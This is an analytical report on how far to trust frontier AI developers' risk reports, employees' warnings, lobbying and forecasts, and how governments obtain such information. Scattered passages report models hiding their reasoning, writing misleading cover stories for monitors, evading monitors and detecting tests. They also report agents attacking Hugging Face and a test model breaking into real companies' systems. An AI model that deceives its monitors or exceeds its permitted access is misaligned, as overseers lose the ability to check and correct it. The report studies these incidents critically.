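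| Selection | Anthropic left an informative incident out of its August report | Let a reviewer choose which incidents to include |
| Definition | Anthropic changed its weapons threshold between February and August | Give results under both the old and new definitions |
| Redaction | METR could not publish most of its best evidence on research speed | Let a second reviewer read the full report |

Delays in reporting matter more as progress gets faster. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared 113 days later. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points on its index in that time, six times Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. A review can be correct about the models it covers, but readers may learn little from it about the models the company is using by the time they read it.

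Redaction has attracted the most criticism, partly because METR can publicly disclose when it happens. Selection is harder to notice, since a company does not have to list the incidents it left out or the reviews it never requested. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August report, but Zvi points out that it had not done so when the report came out. METR arranged its reviews with the company itself.

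None of these remedies would have revealed the missing biology filters before April, because Anthropic itself did not know about the problem until then. A reviewer who asked for everything the company knew would have received the same wrong answer as the public.

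## What do employees say that their companies do not?

Employees sometimes know things that their company's leaders don't. In May 2026, someone who asked only OpenAI's leaders about its agents would probably not have heard about the message board that one of its teams had noticed.

Employees don't see everything either. Buck and Anders point out that companies compartmentalize some work. They guess that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher doesn't. Staff know most about safety training and how their colleagues react to bad news. They know much less about other companies, and often rely on the same rumours as outsiders. They can also misjudge their own products. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it.

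Employees' accounts usually mix what they have seen with what they expect. For example, an employee may describe watching a model hide its reasoning, which is information that outsiders lack, and then predict that such models will escape human control within ten years. Outsiders who knew the same facts might make a different prediction.

### Two open letters

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body,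 and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. The letter contained no new facts about any model.

In July 2026, 1,386 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees of frontier developers (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Her guess implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. The number of signatures shows that more than a few dissidents want to slow down. We know less about the views of employees who didn't sign, who may have disagreed, never seen the letter or worried about their jobs.

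### What named insiders report

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He says this is partly because the models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. He adds that the models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

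The first cause is a partial answer to Buck and Anders' question about how training affects a model's private working, since Pachocki thinks the boundary between that working and the supervised output is blurring. He reports the results of OpenAI's own evaluations but gives no figures. His expectation that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement also rests on internal results, which he does not describe, so readers cannot judge how well they support it. He also believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He can base this on what he has seen at OpenAI, but he is partly guessing about its competitors.

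Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee about an essay by Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable. Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations and proposals, which the company's statistics do not cover. OpenAI published the essay on its own website, so it was hardly trying to hide what he said. This is one person's account of his own working day, but if many researchers work like this, human supervision of agents means less than the companies' descriptions suggest. Selsam also predicted that models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not.

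Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Only an insider could report this, but it is very hard to check because he did not identify the people or repeat what they said. He also told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

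Coxon's best-known claim is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood but were caught in a race. But when Axios asked about Anthropic's conduct, he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His complaint about Anthropic is mainly that competition will force it to do so later. Most people who read his resignation post, which had over 115 million views within a day or so, probably never saw what he told Axios. Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press's questions about the post (Huamani, 2026).

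Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon without resigning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The percentage is a forecast that he did not explain. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet is much closer to an observation, because he would presumably know if there were one. That statement does not contradict Anthropic's risk reports, which mostly cover existing models.

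David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning around the start of October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he wrote that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes a passage in which Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

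Robinson concludes that frontier developers should run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. Someone could accept what he saw and still think this too slow or too expensive. But he oversaw the system cards and had come to think that OpenAI was not careful enough, which the cards themselves could not show. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Joshua Achiam, who still works there, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct".

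Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI more than two years before he testified on 30 September. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. If inside knowledge gives about two and a half months of foresight, as Buck and Anders estimate, whatever he knew about OpenAI's methods was out of date long before he testified. He relied mainly on published accounts of the Hugging Face attack and on Selsam's statement, and he used the word "apparently" when he described how OpenAI had trained the models involved. His knowledge of how the company's leaders behave may have stayed current longer, but he said only that he had lost confidence in them. It makes more sense to treat him as a well-informed outside forecaster than as a witness to OpenAI's current work.

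### The anonymous accounts of November

Anonymous staff had already expressed concern in August, when a source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had changed how people at the companies thought about safe scaling (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

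Her sources said these models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover stories" to satisfy human monitors. These claims describe events, so somebody could check them against the companies' records. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products built on them.

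Astra had evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company pushed it to. Mills does not explain whether the newer models hid their reasoning under similar pressure or did so unprompted. Unprompted concealment would be much more worrying, because it would suggest that the models conceal things in ordinary work too. She also does not say how many of her two dozen sources saw the tests themselves, or whether they could all be describing the same few events.

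OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies what the sources said about the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* noted that her article includes no response from executives to another of the sources' fears, that executives will choose profits over safety.

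Anthropic's reply is also a good objection to keeping the strongest models in-house, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal.

### Who speaks, and who stays silent

A journalist hears from the people who want to talk. Suppose that 20% of a company's researchers are seriously alarmed, and that each of them is ten times as likely as a calmer colleague to speak to a reporter. The alarmed share of those who speak is then

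(10 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.71

In this hypothetical case, a reporter with 24 sources would hear alarm from about 17 of them and might conclude that most of the company felt the same way. But if alarmed employees are more afraid of losing their jobs, a reporter may instead hear from too few of them. So Mills's report is better evidence that serious concern exists inside both companies than of how common it is.

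Resignations have a similar problem, because people leave jobs for several reasons at once. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), which covers an earlier wave of warnings in February, mentions an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. A public resignation over safety also gets far more attention than a colleague's decision to stay, even when both people have the same information.

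Owning shares also makes employees' motives harder to judge. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, and argued that he had nothing to gain from raising its value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares are a reason to doubt him if warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising, and a reason to believe him if warnings frighten investors. The same uncertainty applies to anonymous employees. IBTimes UK reported that on the day Mills's report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading for the first time. Mills's report may have had nothing to do with the fall, but staff who own shares cannot count on profiting from bad news about safety.

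Insiders' forecasts are also less independent of each other than they look. Hubinger and Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, both put the risk that AI kills everyone above 10%. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* complains that a "rationalist" subculture preoccupied with human extinction has great influence in the AI world, and that many of those raising the alarm know little outside computing, though it still says the safety concerns deserve attention. People who share friends and reading lists will often arrive at similar estimates, so two such estimates should not persuade us twice as much as one. This objection is weaker against Robinson, whom Achiam described as coming to the work without fixed opinions about existential risk.

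Insiders have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. One anecdote does not establish how often such forecasts fail, but it shows that working at a frontier developer does not prevent overconfidence.

### Insiders who are less worried

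Some of the people who raised the alarm also reported reassuring things. Pachocki writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of methods OpenAI had long been developing. He has an obvious interest in saying this about his company's main product, though his essay mostly argues for caution. Zvi describes Tomek Korbak, another OpenAI safety researcher, as one of the louder voices of concern about Astra's alignment problems and how hard the model is to monitor. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model can behave better on average while its developer gets worse at noticing when it behaves badly.

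Others defend iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing models early and learning from how people use them. Robinson now thinks it is inadequate for agents, but he told WBOI in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that it had worked well for chatbots and that the dangers he feared most, in which people lose control of AI, were probably still some way off. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon went further and called the approach a massive success. Roon argued that if scaling much further proves too dangerous, the company will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment. This is a fair defence of learning from small mistakes, but it is much weaker if one of the mistakes could be irreversible.

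Coxon, too, thought that fear could distort judgement inside the companies. He described paranoia about OpenAI and China that sometimes felt excessive and that people used to justify pushing ahead. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed credited hiring more than AI for the speed of progress. Staff also told Buck and Anders that private information had barely changed their views on misalignment. Their accounts deserve some weight, although they spoke before the incidents of summer 2026.

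These people disagree with their more alarmed colleagues about how soon the danger will arrive, what is causing the progress, and whether existing methods are adequate. None of them claims that the unreleased models are weaker than the companies suggest.

### What staff may say, and to whom

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released most former employees from their promises. Employees still have to keep the company's secrets, so they can usually publish an opinion about the dangers of AI but not the test result that led them to it. This may be one reason their public statements contain many forecasts and few figures.

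Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes their accounts. Korbak's job included coordinating with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked secrets, which he denies. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

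OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this in an open letter. According to Zvi, the company then referred to a further breach of trust that they had not mentioned. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Understanding AI argues that the remaining staff can't easily tell either, since a company that had punished critics would have every reason to deny it. Not long before, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

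The three had been worried about a change OpenAI had made to its models' architecture, which let them think for longer before producing each token of their written reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less for monitors to read. Pachocki's essay attributes the models' growing ability to think without writing to better pretraining and does not mention any such change, though OpenAI may have made it after the essay. The researchers' warning is therefore more useful than another estimate of the chance of extinction to an outsider trying to judge whether monitoring will keep working.

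Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same kind of role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

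An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may be the first to notice a problem, yet fall outside SB 53's protection. The law's list of recipients also excludes journalists and METR, so it would not have protected Mills's sources for talking to her. It would protect someone in Korbak's position who took a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but not for raising the same concern with an outside evaluator.

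The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect current and former workers who report dangers or violations to the federal government or within their company. The bill had not left committee by the end of 2025. In late November 2026, after Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year.

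Companies can also restrict what outside reviewers publish from conversations with employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo's team may talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

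## Do developers' interests distort what they say?

Employees who warn about an unreleased model may own shares whose value depends on it, and the company that built it has far more at stake. Some critics think developers exaggerate their models' abilities in order to attract investors and customers and win rules that burden their rivals. Others think developers play down abilities and dangers so they can avoid government interference and keep releasing products.

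The same company could use warnings as advertising and reassurances as a cover-up, since it tells investors and regulators about different things. But anyone who reads every warning and reassurance this way will never find a statement that counts in a company's favour. A motive to mislead is a reason to check a claim against evidence about the models or the company's conduct.

### Exaggeration

There isn't much evidence that developers invent abilities their models lack. If they exaggerated their models' current abilities, outside testers would regularly find the models weaker than advertised. Testers sometimes do find this. For example, OpenAI's claim that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 was true only with OpenAI's own software. But outsiders also confirmed that Astra was much better than its predecessor at attacking software, and METR thought Anthropic's research had sped up more than the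 company had publicly admitted.

The charge that developers' interests distort what they say is harder to dismiss when it concerns the rules they ask for. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out in November that large US developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their lead. He quotes Max von Thun, a competition policy specialist, who thinks the companies' views are "genuinely held". Von Thun added that the companies had no "huge moats" (lasting advantages that keep competitors out) and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

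Chinese open-weight models are a real commercial threat. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese developers have become the global default for open-weight AI. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and promised to release its weights within two weeks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, above GPT-6 Astra and below only Opus 5.5. Stokel-Walker cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by just over four months.

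David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in July of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denied this and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He did want mandatory safety tests for all models, strict controls on chip exports, and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones.

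OpenAI's position was less consistent. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Yet OpenAI joined dozens of companies in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open models, which Anthropic refused to sign.

A rule that applies to everyone can still favour large companies. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Developers also can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a law that required them to do so would effectively ban open weights. But Amodei is right that safeguards on such models are hard to enforce, even if Anthropic benefits from that argument. Anthropic's support for a law doesn't show whether it sincerely cares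 about safety or wants an advantage over competitors, because either motive could lead it to support the same law.

### Playing down the risk

Evidence for the opposite charge, that developers understate risks, would include internal records more alarming than their public statements, hidden incidents, and lobbying against binding rules. There is some evidence of each. METR found Anthropic's evidence on research speed more worrying than the August risk report indicated, and OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

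Companies can also disclose an incident but describe it mildly. Google confirmed that its Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after unexpectedly gaining internet access. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Google does not consider this misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. If Gemini did stop, it behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on. But Anthropic also blamed the test setup at first, and revised its explanation within two months. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts could check whether Google's explanation is better supported than Anthropic's first one.

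In September, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee about an AI law, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). On this lobbying evidence, the charge of avoiding regulation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Yet Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same month that the companies' voluntary safety frameworks should become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies to enforce them. This would require relatively little change from OpenAI if it already follows its own framework, but would make the framework much harder to abandon later.

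The most direct evidence of understatement would be proof that executives privately believe something worse than they tell the public. Coxon said many do, but named nobody.

### Executives who ask to slow down

A statement is usually more believable if it harms the person who makes it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6–12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

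He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support.

Investors reacted as if the call for a slowdown might cost the industry money. Several major AI stocks fell by 4–8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). But Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, so the losses fell on other companies' shareholders. The analyst Gene Munster thought the market had overreacted. He compared the slowdown to driving at 195 miles per hour instead of 200, and still expected Anthropic to have a "blockbuster" share sale.

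Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". If every developer slows down equally, the leaders stay in front. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but objected to limits negotiated by the leading developers. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called pacing a "ninja move" that could serve both safety and business. He also warned that it might give open-source AI an advantage, which would hurt Anthropic.

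A simple calculation shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months of progress at the current pace, then slow to a fraction *r* of that pace while their Chinese competitors continue as before. The lead disappears after

t = L / (1 − r)

months. With Mozilla's four months and a halved pace, that is eight months. The real figure might be longer, because developers who learn from the leading models would also have less to copy. Still, a slowdown that bound only American companies would clearly be against Anthropic's interest.

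The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei combined the slowdown with tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and measures against copying American models. This package fits Anthropic's interests much better than the slowdown alone. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the real motive was market dominance, since the same companies were still acquiring computing power, releasing models and preparing share sales. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also gave little weight to the training that OpenAI and Anthropic had interrupted over the summer.

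AI companies' requests for exemptions from competition law are another reason for suspicion. The law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the public should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while asking for new rules, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*. He did not name Anthropic, but it had asked for permission to work with competitors on slowing some kinds of development.

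Anthropic adopted one part of Amodei's plan alone, committing to admit outside evaluators before any competitor had to. This was the part that most clearly disadvantaged the company, because it increased the chance that someone would find and publish its mistakes. In his follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The delayed release of Mythos is partial evidence for this.

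Other critics think Amodei still understates the danger. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

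None of these critics shows that Amodei is hiding what he believes. His willingness to accept scrutiny is fairly good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, but it is weak evidence that he has judged its size correctly or chosen the best remedy.

### Interests on the other side

The people who rejected the slowdown had interests too. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers need. In August he said developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*) reported that by mid-September Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He also told CBS News that the US should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". Stan (2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*) reported that Huang later pressed Amodei about his warnings at the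 White House.

None of Huang's reported remarks would justify putting the risk at exactly zero, though he may be right that it is low. A slowdown could also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so his denial serves Nvidia's interests at least as well as Amodei's warning serves Anthropic's.

Mark Zuckerberg made a more careful argument. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that companies already have good reasons to be cautious, because customers will not want agents that disobey them and the law makes companies pay for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators and said Meta would put most of its computing power into products rather than a race towards recursive self-improvement.

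This shows that one company can slow down voluntarily, at least for one product, but not that liability works for the disasters Amodei fears. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent damage above that amount. If Meta is trying to catch up, it also has more to gain from a rule that lets each developer set its own pace.

Donald Trump went much further, calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax in posts that RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reproduces. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He offered no evidence about the models. He wanted more data centres, which he considered the greatest engine of economic development in history.

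NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message* reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as an attack on regulation, but it is also an argument that the leaders are sincere. But industry leaders sometimes support rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration, and its rivals complained that the law would protect Philip Morris's position as market leader.

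Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future as saying that nobody can really trust the executives, "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation. These views are consistent, because executives can be right about a danger and still be self-serving about who should control it.

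### Six forecasts

Past forecasts offer a test that does not depend on guessing anyone's motives. The table covers six well-known ones by leaders of frontier developers.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed | No agreed judge |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI that can do a mid-level engineer's work | End of 2025 | Probably missed, perhaps by months | No agreed judge |
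| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed across the industry; disputed at Anthropic | An Anthropic executive and the press |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |
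| Hassabis, January 2026: 50% chance of human-level general AI before 2030 | End of 2029 | Open | Nobody yet |

Musk's is the easiest of the four past forecasts to score, although "smarter" is vague. The Princeton study found that in July 2026, AI agents still could not produce an acceptable paper on questions that human researchers had already answered.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that in 2025, Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that could effectively work as a mid-level engineer. Meta does not seem to have published figures that would settle this, but Anthropic's session data suggest that he expected it too soon. In late 2025, Claude still failed at about three quarters of open-ended coding problems, which a mid-level engineer probably would not, though it solved most of them by May. IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code* notes that Meta later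 laid off about 8,000 people, but the layoffs don't show that AI could do their jobs.

At the event recorded in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Later accounts made the forecast easier to meet. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of 2025, and The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* reported only that he expected it "eventually".

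HNGN judged the forecast accurate for Anthropic but not for other software companies, where it put the share at 25–40% without naming a source. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, also considered the forecast a success, saying in February 2026, "Dario predicted 90%… and today it's effectively 100%." But by Anthropic's own conservative measure, the share was still below 90% in May, eight months after the deadline. Amodei had spoken about code in general, so the forecast was wrong in its ordinary sense.

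Altman stated a goal more than a forecast, and he warned that OpenAI might fail to reach it. Because OpenAI also judged the result, its success is weak evidence of its foresight.

The two open forecasts come from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei's covered the whole job, from working out what users need to running the finished software, according to InformatiqueNews' *Le patron d’Anthropic, Dario Amodei, nous fait froid dans le dos* (2026). Hassabis gave even odds, which are hard to prove wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% gets

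(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

whatever happens. Only many such forecasts together could show whether Hassabis is well calibrated.

Developers sometimes allow a wide margin of error when they judge their own forecasts. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". Every miss in the table so far falls within that margin.

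### Outsiders were often too slow

Outside forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The two groups' Brier scores, which range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), were about 0.84 and 0.95. More recently, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of Anthropic's acceleration was also too low.

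The insiders and outsiders answered different questions, so these results do not show that insiders forecast better. The outsiders underestimated test scores, while Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei overestimated how soon AI would match people or take over their work. If models improve faster on tests than in ordinary jobs, both groups could have made these mistakes without any financial motive. HNGN mentions another innocent explanation for Amodei's error, that working at the frontier may have skewed his sense of how fast everyone else was moving.

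The two groups also still disagree about the long run. The median expert in the institute's June 2026 survey expected human-level general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Hassabis gave even odds to a date two decades earlier, although the institute used a demanding definition that he may not share.

Six forecasts are far too few to measure anyone's bias, and only four have reached their deadlines. If we count Altman's as the one success, a forecaster who was right half the time would do this badly or worse about 31% of the time. The selection of forecasts matters even more, because journalists repeat bold predictions and cautious ones rarely become famous enough to appear in a table like this.

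The table also can't show whether developers understate risk, because none of its forecasts is about harm. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet is about harm, and its deadline falls between March and September 2027. But he predicted only that a swarm *could* do this, so the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong. Anthropic could make the claim testable by choosing a simulated network in advance and letting outsiders judge whether its agents can take over that network.

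## Why do governments depend on these accounts, and how do they get them?

An official who wants to know what a released model can do can subscribe to it. But the official can't learn from a subscription what the developer's unreleased models can do, how many agents work on its research, how quickly that research is moving, or how often an agent nearly causes serious harm. Even the developers can be slow to notice near misses, as Anthropic was with its own break-ins. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast progress is speeding up, because most research happens inside the companies.

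Officials may also underestimate the models they can use. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) argued that the year's advances were most noticeable in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. Ordinary chatbot users saw little change, because older models already answered their questions well enough.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on using AI to build AI, with participants from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants disagreed widely about how far such automation would go, but broadly agreed that it could take governments by surprise. Research could speed up enormously inside a company and have few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside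 it. The report warns that better data might not settle the disagreement, because people who expect runaway progress and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how research works. An official who only has to apply a rule does not need the disagreement to be settled.

### One rule, three documents

Suppose that once AI has doubled the pace of a developer's research, a law requires the developer to protect its models better against theft and to monitor all its internal AI development. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic plans to take similar steps by the time it reaches its own threshold.

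An official who reads Anthropic's public risk report on 14 August 2026 concludes that the rule does not apply because, according to Benzinga, the company does not yet believe AI has doubled its pace.

An official with the private version would have known more, but outsiders can't say whether it would have changed the decision, because Anthropic has not published it. METR, which had read both versions and much other material, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. But the private report was still the company's own argument. An official could use it to ask better questions, such as which estimates the company had considered and rejected, and would then need someone who could judge the answers.

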